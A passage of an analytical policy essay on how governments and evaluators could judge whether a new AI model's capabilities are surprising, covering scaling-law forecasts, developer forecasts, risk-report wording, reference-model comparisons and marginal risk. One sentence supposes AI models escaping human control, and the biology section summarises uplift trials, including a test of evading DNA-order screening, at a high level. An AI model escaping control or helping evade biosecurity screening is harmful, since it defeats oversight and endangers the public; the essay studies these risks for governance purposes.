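Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their laws to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They could often predict when a supposedly emergent ability would appear, using only models that scored slightly better than chance. They registered predictions in May 2024, and these held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. On tests of AI agents, which must take many actions in a row, they predicted GPT-4's score from much weaker models without knowing its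 training compute.

This record is impressive, but the GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, so nobody could have made it before GPT-4 existed. The method is best for judging whether one ability is surprising given a model's other abilities, for example whether an agent is unusually good at attacking computer networks. It would also need harder tests today, because some of the eight benchmarks Ruan and colleagues used are saturated. GPT-4 already scored 95% on HellaSwag and 92% on GSM8K.

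### Forecasting a sudden ability during training

Some abilities appear abruptly partway through a training run, while the loss falls smoothly. The standard example is the induction head, a small circuit that lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

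Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when an ability would emerge during training. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and different random starting points. The warning sign was a simple circuit that looks back at the previous token and forms before the induction head. The warning came a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

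To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not develop the ability. In one artificial language, the simpler circuit was useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction was impossible. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well as the circuit removed these false alarms. Howe then fixed a rule that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. The resulting range covered all five new runs, which used a learning rate not used in the earlier experiments.

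These results come from work on a much smaller scale than frontier training. Howe trained models with only two layers, forecast one ability, and worked alone on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers already knew which circuit to look for, but they know of no such precursor for most dangerous abilities. A frontier developer also usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no repeated runs from which to learn the timing. Even if the method worked on large models, only someone who could inspect a model during training could use it.

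### Reinforcement learning and computing at run time

Most of these forecasts deal with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, including the use of more compute while the model answers. A forecast based only on pretraining will therefore tend to be too low.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. They proposed a separate law for this stage:

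pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. (A and B have different meanings here than in the pretraining formula.)

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. Its pass rate will be 53% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000. A training method with a ceiling of 70% would bring it to 65% after the same 100,000 hours. At this stage, switching to that method would raise the pass rate more than doubling the compute again. Khatri and colleagues found real differences of this size. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

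Their law accurately predicted a model's performance after 100,000 GPU-hours of training from its performance over the first 50,000. This extrapolated over only a doubling of compute, compared with a factor of 1,000 or more for GPT-4. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

Predictions for other subjects are harder. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same training in mathematics. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The fitted curves were also more reliable for some training data and subjects than for others. A curve for mathematics is therefore a poor baseline for a subject such as biology.

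The compute used at run time adds another unknown. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. But a test score based on one attempt per problem isn't enough to calculate the score for many attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems that a model solved within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, the single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

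Some researchers have included this extra computing in the scaling law. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) studied models that process the same input in several parallel streams. More streams lowered the training loss at every amount of data but did not always raise scores on HumanEval. Going from one stream to eight raised a 4.4-billion-parameter model's score from 19.5% to 25.0% but left a 1.6-billion-parameter model's score unchanged at 18.3%.

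*Parcae* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. It kept the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula but replaced N with the number of parameters the model would have if every pass used its own layers. An outsider therefore can't predict such a model's loss from its parameter count without also knowing how many passes it makes.

### When a model beats the prediction

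Suppose a developer announces a model trained with 5.9 × 10²³ operations. An analyst using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants expects a loss of 1.97, but the model reaches 1.92. There are at least four possible explanations for this gap.

| Explanation | How it could produce a loss of 1.92 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm | The new method needs a tenth of the compute for the same loss | Small models trained with the new method also beat the old law |
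| Undisclosed compute | The run really used 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations | Records of the chips and how long they ran |
| Bad fit | The original constants predicted 1.92 all along | Other near-best fits also predict about 1.92 |
| Real break | The law holds for smaller models but fails at this size | Models of intermediate size, trained in the same way, show where the curve bends |

What a government should do next depends on the explanation. A better algorithm could spread to other developers and make the same ability cheaper for all of them. Undisclosed compute suggests the developer has more chips, or is using more of them, than other states believed. A bad fit means the surprise was due to the forecaster's mistake. A real break in the trend would be a reason to distrust forecasts for the next, larger model too.

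Outsiders usually can't tell these explanations apart because they don't know how much compute the developer used. Using Ruan and colleagues' method, an analyst could work out that a model is as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be. The developer might have got the same test scores by using 10²⁶ operations with a method as efficient as Llama 2's, or 10²⁵ with a method ten times as efficient. More testing would measure the model's ability more accurately, but it wouldn't show which of the two happened.

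Publishing the size of the pretraining run would help only partly, because the developer could also have used more reinforcement learning or changed the training data. Published research is also little help in ruling out a bad fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that many omit details needed to reproduce their results.

An outside analyst can still report that a model did better than a scaling law predicted for an assumed amount of compute. The report should state the assumption because, with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a threefold error in the compute changes the expected loss by about 0.03, more than half of the gap in this example. The developer is in a much better position because it knows how much compute it used and can train small models with the old and new methods to find out whether the algorithm made the difference.

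## Holding a developer to its own forecasts

A developer knows how much computing power it plans to use, what data it will train on and how its small trial models performed. It can fit a scaling law to those trial runs before the main training run begins, so its forecast is usually the best-informed baseline. That forecast is also the easiest baseline to manipulate, because the same company makes the forecast, builds the model and often runs the tests.

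### Reasons to predict high, low or vaguely

Suppose a company has to notify its government whenever a model beats the company's own forecast. If it forecast a score of 159 and its model scored 160, it would have to report the result. Had it forecast 170, it could have released a much stronger model without reporting anything. It could also have kept its honest forecast of 159 and widened the range, since almost no result would beat 159 plus or minus 30.

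A low forecast helps a developer under a different kind of rule, one that requires precautions as soon as the developer expects a dangerous ability. A company that forecasts a score of 150 can put off precautions that a forecast of 159 would have made compulsory. It may also look cautious, because it isn't boasting about its next product. But if the model then scores 160, regulators will see a 10-point surprise and may ask whether the company understands what it is building.

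A government can make these temptations counteract each other by applying both rules to the same forecast. A company that forecasts a score of 170 to avoid reporting a surprise then has to prepare immediately for a model with that score. A company could still get around both rules by forecasting a very wide range, so the government also needs a way to penalise vague forecasts.

Companies also make forecasts for other audiences. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic opened its data to METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down during that period. A forecast of rapid progress might attract investors and support the case for a slowdown, but it might also bring closer scrutiny. An outsider therefore can't tell from incentives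 alone which way a company's public forecasts are likely to be wrong.

### The forecast in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union already asks for one kind of forecast in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), Measure 1.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. They must justify the estimate and state their assumptions, and they can draw on forecasting methods or expert surveys.

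Developers define their own risk tiers, but Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the developer's models have not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier for models that help skilled attackers and a higher one for models that break into a defended network without human help. If it forecasts that its models will reach the higher tier in November 2027 and one does so in January 2027, the gain came 10 months early. An official can calculate this from the two dates, without a trend line or an index.

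The forecast has weaknesses as a baseline. A company may have only a few tiers, so years could pass before anyone can check a prediction. It could also define its next tier so that models reach it very late. The overview mentions no requirement to give a probability for the date or to compare the forecast with what happened.

Outsiders may see only a summary of these documents, but developers must send the EU's AI Office their complete, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must do the same with every update, and record the date of each change and the reason for it. If a company moved its forecast from 2027 to 2029 without announcing it, the AI Office could therefore find the change and the stated reason.

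The AI Office could build an industry-wide baseline from several companies' forecasts, but averaging the dates would not be enough. It would first have to check that the companies' tiers describe the same ability, and then decide whether the baseline is for a typical developer or for the first to reach a tier. If three developers each have a 30% chance of reaching a tier by the end of 2027, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 66%. In practice the companies use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be lower than 66%, but still higher than 30%.

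### Public goals and predictions

OpenAI has published dates for automating its own research. In September 2026 it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A goal is a poor baseline for judging surprise, because companies often set goals they are not sure of meeting. OpenAI's goal of a "research intern" is also vague, since an intern who finished half of the assigned tasks might satisfy one employer and not another. OpenAI itself decided that it had met the goal. A prediction that its agents would complete a stated share of a fixed set of tasks by a given date would be much easier to check.

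Anthropic made a bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but shows that it is hard to score because Anthropic never gave a probability. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, while some of the company's other statements sound more like 25%. The essay's own estimate of the probability was about 6%.

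To make Anthropic's prediction testable, Redwood Research proposed counting it as clearly false if AI obviously could not automate nearly all AI research by the start of July 2027. It also worked backwards from the prediction and concluded that Anthropic should have expected AI to make research engineers about 5 times as fast by September 2026 and to do virtually all of their work by December.

Progress since then looks ahead of that timeline on one measure and behind it on another. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But in November Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so Anthropic's November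 statement probably deserves more weight.

Amodei had earlier forecast the wrong quantity, predicting that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened, and argued that the share of code indicates little about how much useful work gets done. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, but that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

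### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that include estimates of how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's review of the February 2026 report was fairly harsh. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR recommended adding leading indicators, measurements that change before the finished models' scores do.

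The 186-page August report, which covered February to July, did contain leading indicators. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. In the public version, the company wrote that the indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2.

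METR also read the private version, which was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

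The public wording was accurate but gave the wrong impression. If errors in either direction were equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would leave almost an even chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance somewhat, perhaps to a third. A reader who saw only "less than a factor of 2" would have had no reason to think the chance was anywhere near that high.

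METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. The two organisations therefore disagreed little about the facts and mostly about how to describe an estimate very close to the threshold. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by publishing the estimate with its range.

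### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the higher of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

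Doubling here means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. The announcement was in an amendment to the document that companies must file before selling shares, and Zinner compared the successive versions. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its November 10 conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of its current models.

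The day before, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 with a system card saying the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the research is heading rather than a particular model. But an official who read only the system card would have missed the news. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

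It makes sense to let a forecast trigger a safety threshold. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. If the precautions take months to prepare, a company that waits for the scores will start too late.

A company can also have good grounds to expect a doubling before it shows up in any score. Anthropic hasn't published its reasoning, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a simple model of how it might happen. AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, while the supply of computing power grows at its usual rate. In the policy's example, the algorithms would then have to improve 27-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, which is three times the normal pace. If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' labour, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root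 of the increase in labour:

overall speed-up = (1 + √(labour uplift)) / 2

A 9-fold uplift doubles the pace. The 4-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April would multiply the pace by 1.5, and the 12-fold uplift reported in October would multiply it by 2.2. A company that watched the uplift grow from 4 to 12 could expect a doubling before its models' scores showed it. Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace, and guesses that about 10-fold is needed now. The uplift figures come from staff opinion, so the result is only a rough guide.

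The word "expect" still needs a definition in terms of probability. Suppose a company's forecast for next year's pace is bell-shaped, centred on 2.3 times the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This implies a 73% chance that the pace will be at least twice the baseline, which meets the threshold if "expect" means more likely than not, but not if it means 90% confident. Anthropic's policy does not specify a probability. The current policy also gives no dates for the baseline, while an earlier version compared progress with the average from early 2018 to early 2024.

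For an official, the November 10 statement is a useful warning but a very poor baseline. Anthropic did not identify the future models, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. If the pace doubles in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether that was more or less than Anthropic predicted, and if it doesn't, Anthropic can say it expected the acceleration in 2028. Anthropic did show METR its predictions of a future model's metrics, as Mowshowitz notes, but METR listed them among the material it could not share.

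Anyone who has read the statement should now expect faster progress from Anthropic, so a doubling would be less surprising than before. The unexpected event was the company's change of mind in early November. With thresholds of this kind, a revised forecast may be the earliest useful information one government could give another.

### A forecast that others can check

A developer can make its forecasts checkable without revealing its secrets. Before training, it has to fix the quantity and the test, state a range, and deposit the forecast with an outside body. It then has to let that body score the forecast and publish the score.

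For the invented company, a usable forecast might read: "There is a 90% chance that the best model available to most of our staff on March 1 will score between 156 and 162." The forecast should also name the index version, the scaffold, the token budget and who will run the test. It refers to staff access because a company chooses when to release a model and may never release it. Brinsa describes the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees as one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment, because it puts unreleased and public models on the same timeline.

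The company should also give probabilities for a few specific dangers that a general index could miss. For example, it could estimate the chance that the model will complete a named simulated network attack in at least 8 of 10 attempts. Such questions are easy to score because they have yes-or-no answers.

The company then deposits the forecast before the main training run starts. It could give the document to a regulator or an evaluator such as METR. If it doesn't trust anyone with the contents, it can instead deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the document and changes completely if anyone alters a single character. When the company later reveals the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the same. A short forecast needs a long random string added before hashing, or an outsider could try every likely score until one matched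 the code.

Sealing alone doesn't stop a company from depositing one forecast of 150 and another of 170, then revealing whichever turns out better. The third party therefore has to log every deposit and insist on seeing all of them. A company's plans also change during training, for example when it obtains more chips. It should be free to deposit a new forecast with a new date, but the old one should stay on the record and be scored separately.

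A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. A common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company privately thinks there is a 30% chance that its model will pass the attack test. Its expected score is

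0.3 × (q − 1)² + 0.7 × q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21

The company's expected score is lowest, at 0.21, when it states 30%. If it states 90% so that a pass can't surprise anyone, the score rises to 0.57. If it states 5% to delay precautions, the score is 0.27.

Ranges need a different proper scoring rule, the interval score. For a 90% range, it is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The table applies this rule to the invented model's score of 160.

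| 90% range | Company's approach | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 156 to 162 | Honest and well informed | 6 |
| 140 to 180 | Deliberately vague | 40 |
| 167 to 173 | Too high, to avoid a surprise | 6 + 20 × 7 = 146 |
| 147 to 153 | Too low, to put off precautions | 6 + 20 × 7 = 146 |

A single score outside the forecast range proves little, because a well-calibrated 90% range will miss one time in ten. Ten forecasts are better evidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster whose errors are independent has only about a 7% chance of missing three or more. A developer that releases several models a year could build that record in two or three years, or faster if it forecasts several abilities for each model, though those results would be partly correlated.

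A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the company cares about its score. If notifying the government would delay a valuable product, a company might accept a bad score to avoid the delay. It could also make a dishonestly low forecast look accurate by putting little effort into elicitation, so somebody else should run the final test. METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models for its assessment, so it would have needed more access to score forecasts about such models.

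Publishing the forecasts and scores after each model's release would reveal much less than publishing the forecasts in advance, so Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals would hardly apply.

Officials can also use the published record to correct for bias. If a company's last six models scored on average 10 points below its forecasts, an official can subtract 10 points from its next forecast before judging whether the result is a surprise, so the company would gain nothing by always predicting high.

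## Comparing a new model with its predecessor or a reference model

Most safety reports use a simpler baseline than a forecast. The developer runs the same tests on the new model and a reference model (an earlier or rival model) and reports the difference as the gain.

This needs no trend line or compute figures, but it measures the gain, not the surprise. To measure surprise, an analyst also has to state how large a step to expect:

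surprise = (new score − reference score) − (monthly rise of the trend × months between the two models)

The hypothetical model that scored 160 was 8 points better than its predecessor. If the predecessor came out three months earlier, ordinary progress explains 3.75 of those points and leaves 4.25 unexplained. If it came out six and a half months earlier, ordinary progress would explain the whole gain.

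### The choice of reference model

Suppose the invented company's last release scored 152, a rival's later release scored 154, and the company's private model scores 157.

| Reference | Gain of the model that scored 160 | What the gain describes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's last release (152) | 8 points | What the developer's customers can newly do |
| Best public model (154) | 6 points | What anyone can newly do |
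| Developer's last internal model (157) | 3 points | Recent progress in the developer's research |
| People without AI | Measured on a particular task | What the model adds to human ability |

For an official deciding whether to warn another state, the best public model is usually the right reference, because other states can already test it. A company that reported only the 3-point gain would be truthful but would leave out half of the gain over the best public model.

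A human reference is useful because it stays the same when companies release new models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people whom the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018 on predicting and designing the function of biological sequences. The model's average score was above their 75th percentile on both parts of the test, but below the best person's. But human groups are expensive to assemble, and people who have never worked with AI are getting harder to find. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2023.

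The test conditions can matter more than the choice of reference model. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up a low-level computer program. With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview made the program 399 times as fast, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, made it 190 times as fast. But Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with an experimental scaffold, and the older Opus 4.5 reached 252 times with the standard one. Mythos Preview's speedup was about twice as large, about 60% larger, or slightly smaller, depending on which of these figures an analyst compares it with.

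Testing several versions of a model and reporting the best result, as Anthropic does for its automated biology tests, can also distort the comparison. This is a sensible way to find the limit of a model's ability, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five equally capable versions each have a standard error of 5 points, and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. A developer that tested five versions of the new model and one of the old would therefore report an average gain of about 6 points even if the two models were equally capable.

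### The virology protocol trial

One comparison in the same system card used people as well as models. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Each had up to 16 hours. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme with 18 critical points, and a failure at any of these would ruin the whole procedure.

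| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone, with extra tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview had 2.3 fewer critical failures on average than people with Opus 4.6, a reduction of about a third. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview group's protocols as significantly better than those of a control group of six people who had only the internet, but does not say the same about the comparison with Opus 4.6.

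Whether the difference of 2.3 failures is more than chance depends on how much individuals varied. If the standard deviation within each group was 2 failures, the difference is 2.7 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence. If it was 3 failures, the difference is only 1.8 standard errors.

The Opus 4.5 result is a reason for more caution. People using this older model did better than people using Opus 4.6, by one critical failure. That could be due to chance or to a difference in the trials, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. The gain from Mythos Preview is 2.3 measured against Opus 4.6 but 1.3 against Opus 4.5, so part of the larger figure may be due to the Opus 4.6 group doing badly.

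The improvement was also limited to the typical protocol. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, as did the best from the Opus 4.6 group, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Even someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic notes is difficult for experts.

Anthropic counted an average below 1.8 critical failures as a notable result. Another drop of 2.3 would bring the average to 2.0, just above that threshold. But Anthropic didn't publish a prediction of how large the gain would be, so we can't tell from the trial whether the gain was unexpected.

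Other biology tests in the system card had different results. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91. The gain was much clearer on virology questions with images, where the score rose from 0.483 to 0.574. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the safety screening of DNA orders, and when biologists used it to plan catastrophic scenarios, graders found the results consistent with earlier models. An official who heard only about the protocol trial would overestimate the model's overall progress in biology.

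### Release dates and model tiers

A company decides when to release its models, so it has some control over how much each one improves on the last. Suppose a company has a model 8 points better than its predecessor, and its government requires it to report any gain of more than 5 points. The company could release a weaker version with half the gain, then the full model a month later, and report neither. It might do this even if it isn't trying to evade the rule, since frequent small updates are often good business.

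The dates used for the two models must also mark the same kind of event. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, and announced the model on April 7. The gap from release to announcement is about two months, so the expected gain on a trend of 15 points a year is about 2.5 points. Measuring to the staff's first access instead would give a gap of less than a month and an expected gain of about 1 point. That early version was also weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April, so its date shouldn't be paired with the later version's scores.

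When a developer adds a new tier of models, the measured gain also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Suppose a developer's standard model scores 152, its first model in a larger, more expensive tier scores 160, and its next standard model scores 155. The new standard model is 5 points worse than the release before it but 3 points better than its predecessor in the same tier. Both comparisons are valid. Comparing models within a tier shows how the developer's methods are improving, while comparing the new model with the best model in any tier shows whether anything new has become possible.

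Mythos Preview was the first model in a new tier, so part of its gain over Opus 4.6 probably came from the move to a larger model. The later Opus 4.7 supports this explanation, since its result was almost back on the old trend line.

### Rules that use a reference model

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference model to determine how much scrutiny a new model needs. A developer can treat an earlier model as a "safe reference model" for a given risk if it was on the market before the Code came out, or if it has passed the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report. The developer must also know the model's characteristics well and have no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

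For a given risk, a new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip independent outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its report every six months.

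A strict reading of the benchmark condition would exclude almost every model. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks on a new model that is exactly as capable as the reference model. By chance, the new model will be ahead on about half of them, and it has only about a one in a thousand chance of being ahead on none. The Code therefore allows a "negligible margin of error" and lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, but it sets no number for either allowance. It also doesn't clearly prevent a model that qualified with a minor gain from becoming the next reference model once it has completed its own assessment.

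The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a numerical rule that no longer applies. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute was at least four times that of the last model to be comprehensively assessed. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling both compute and algorithmic efficiency raises it fourfold. The policy also required an assessment after six months' worth of further training and other improvements in elicitation. In the current policy's example of a normal year, effective compute rises 9-fold. At that rate, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually come first.

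Under this rule, a series of small increases would eventually trigger an assessment, because the reference model changed only after a full assessment. If each release used 50% more effective compute than the last, the third would use 3.4 times as much as the reference model, and the fourth would use 5.1 times as much, which would trigger an assessment.

Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, replaced the effective-compute multiple with a judgement. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must now publish a discussion of how the new model changes its risk analysis. Anthropic applied this rule to Mythos Preview without saying how many points or what multiple would count as significant. The rule can cover a jump in one dangerous field that wouldn't show up in effective compute, but outsiders can't calculate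 whether it applies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to using surprise as a trigger. It applies to all frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and to small updates and distilled models (which learn from the outputs of a stronger model) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The framework does not define what increase OpenAI would expect, so careful employees could disagree about whether an update qualifies.

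### Marginal risk

Companies often use a reference model to judge danger as well as ability. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk without it

A new model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond existing tools, depends on which tools count as existing. Suppose a novice would have a 2% chance of completing some harmful project with the tools of 2021, a 10% chance with the best AI model already on the market, and an 11% chance with a new model. The new model's marginal risk is 9 percentage points against the 2021 tools but 1 point against the best existing model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which of these two kinds of baseline they used.

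The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that it shouldn't be blamed for what people could already do with a search engine and a textbook. If safeguards on one product wouldn't make anyone safer, the money is better spent elsewhere. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the approach generally sensible and note that a difference in risk is usually easier to measure than the total risk of a rare catastrophe.

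They are much more doubtful about using a competitor's model as the baseline. At least six companies' safety frameworks did this in some form by October 2025, and OpenAI's is among the most explicit. If a rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

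Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. The conditions limit how far OpenAI could go, but the least careful rival sets that limit. The conditions are also hard to check, because a company rarely knows a competitor's full capabilities or safeguards.

Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a second unprotected model adds little risk. For misuse, the assumption holds only if malicious users know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. For accidents, the harm grows with the number of people exposed. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

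Meta's 2025 framework used the most extreme form of this comparison. A model met its critical threshold only if a catastrophe scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each released a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would meet the threshold on a literal reading, because the attack could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable.

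The announcement may be the part of OpenAI's clause that is useful to an official. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards and gave the required explanation, it would in effect tell every government that a rival had reached a dangerous level of capability.

### Many small steps

An industry can become far more capable without any single release looking important. Suppose a government wants to know about any model that scores more than 5 points above its predecessor. If a developer releases six models, each 4 points better than its predecessor, none of them exceeds the threshold, but together they add 24 points, which is 19 months of progress at 15 points a year.

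Williams and colleagues describe a similar build-up of risk across companies, in which each accepts a small increase that seems reasonable on its own. They contrast this with a stricter principle in European transport regulation, which avoids the build-up by requiring each new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

A rule about AI capability can't forbid every increase, but it can use a different baseline. One option is to compare every new model with the original model. Another is to count the total gain since the last alarm.

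| Release | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain over fixed reference of 140 | Gain since last alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 148 | 4 | 8, alarm | 8, alarm |
| 3 | 152 | 4 | 12, alarm | 4 |
| 4 | 156 | 4 | 16, alarm | 8, alarm |
| 5 | 160 | 4 | 20, alarm | 4 |
| 6 | 164 | 4 | 24, alarm | 8, alarm |

With a fixed reference, every release after the first is flagged. The rule becomes an absolute threshold at 145 and can no longer identify which later models are unusual. Testers also have to keep the old model running or link its scores to the new model's through an index.

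Fixed references work better for judging danger. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so small gains since then add up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet EU and Californian law, keeps the 2021 baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers the choice between fixed and moving standards an open question. It warns that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while moving standards may allow "risk creep".

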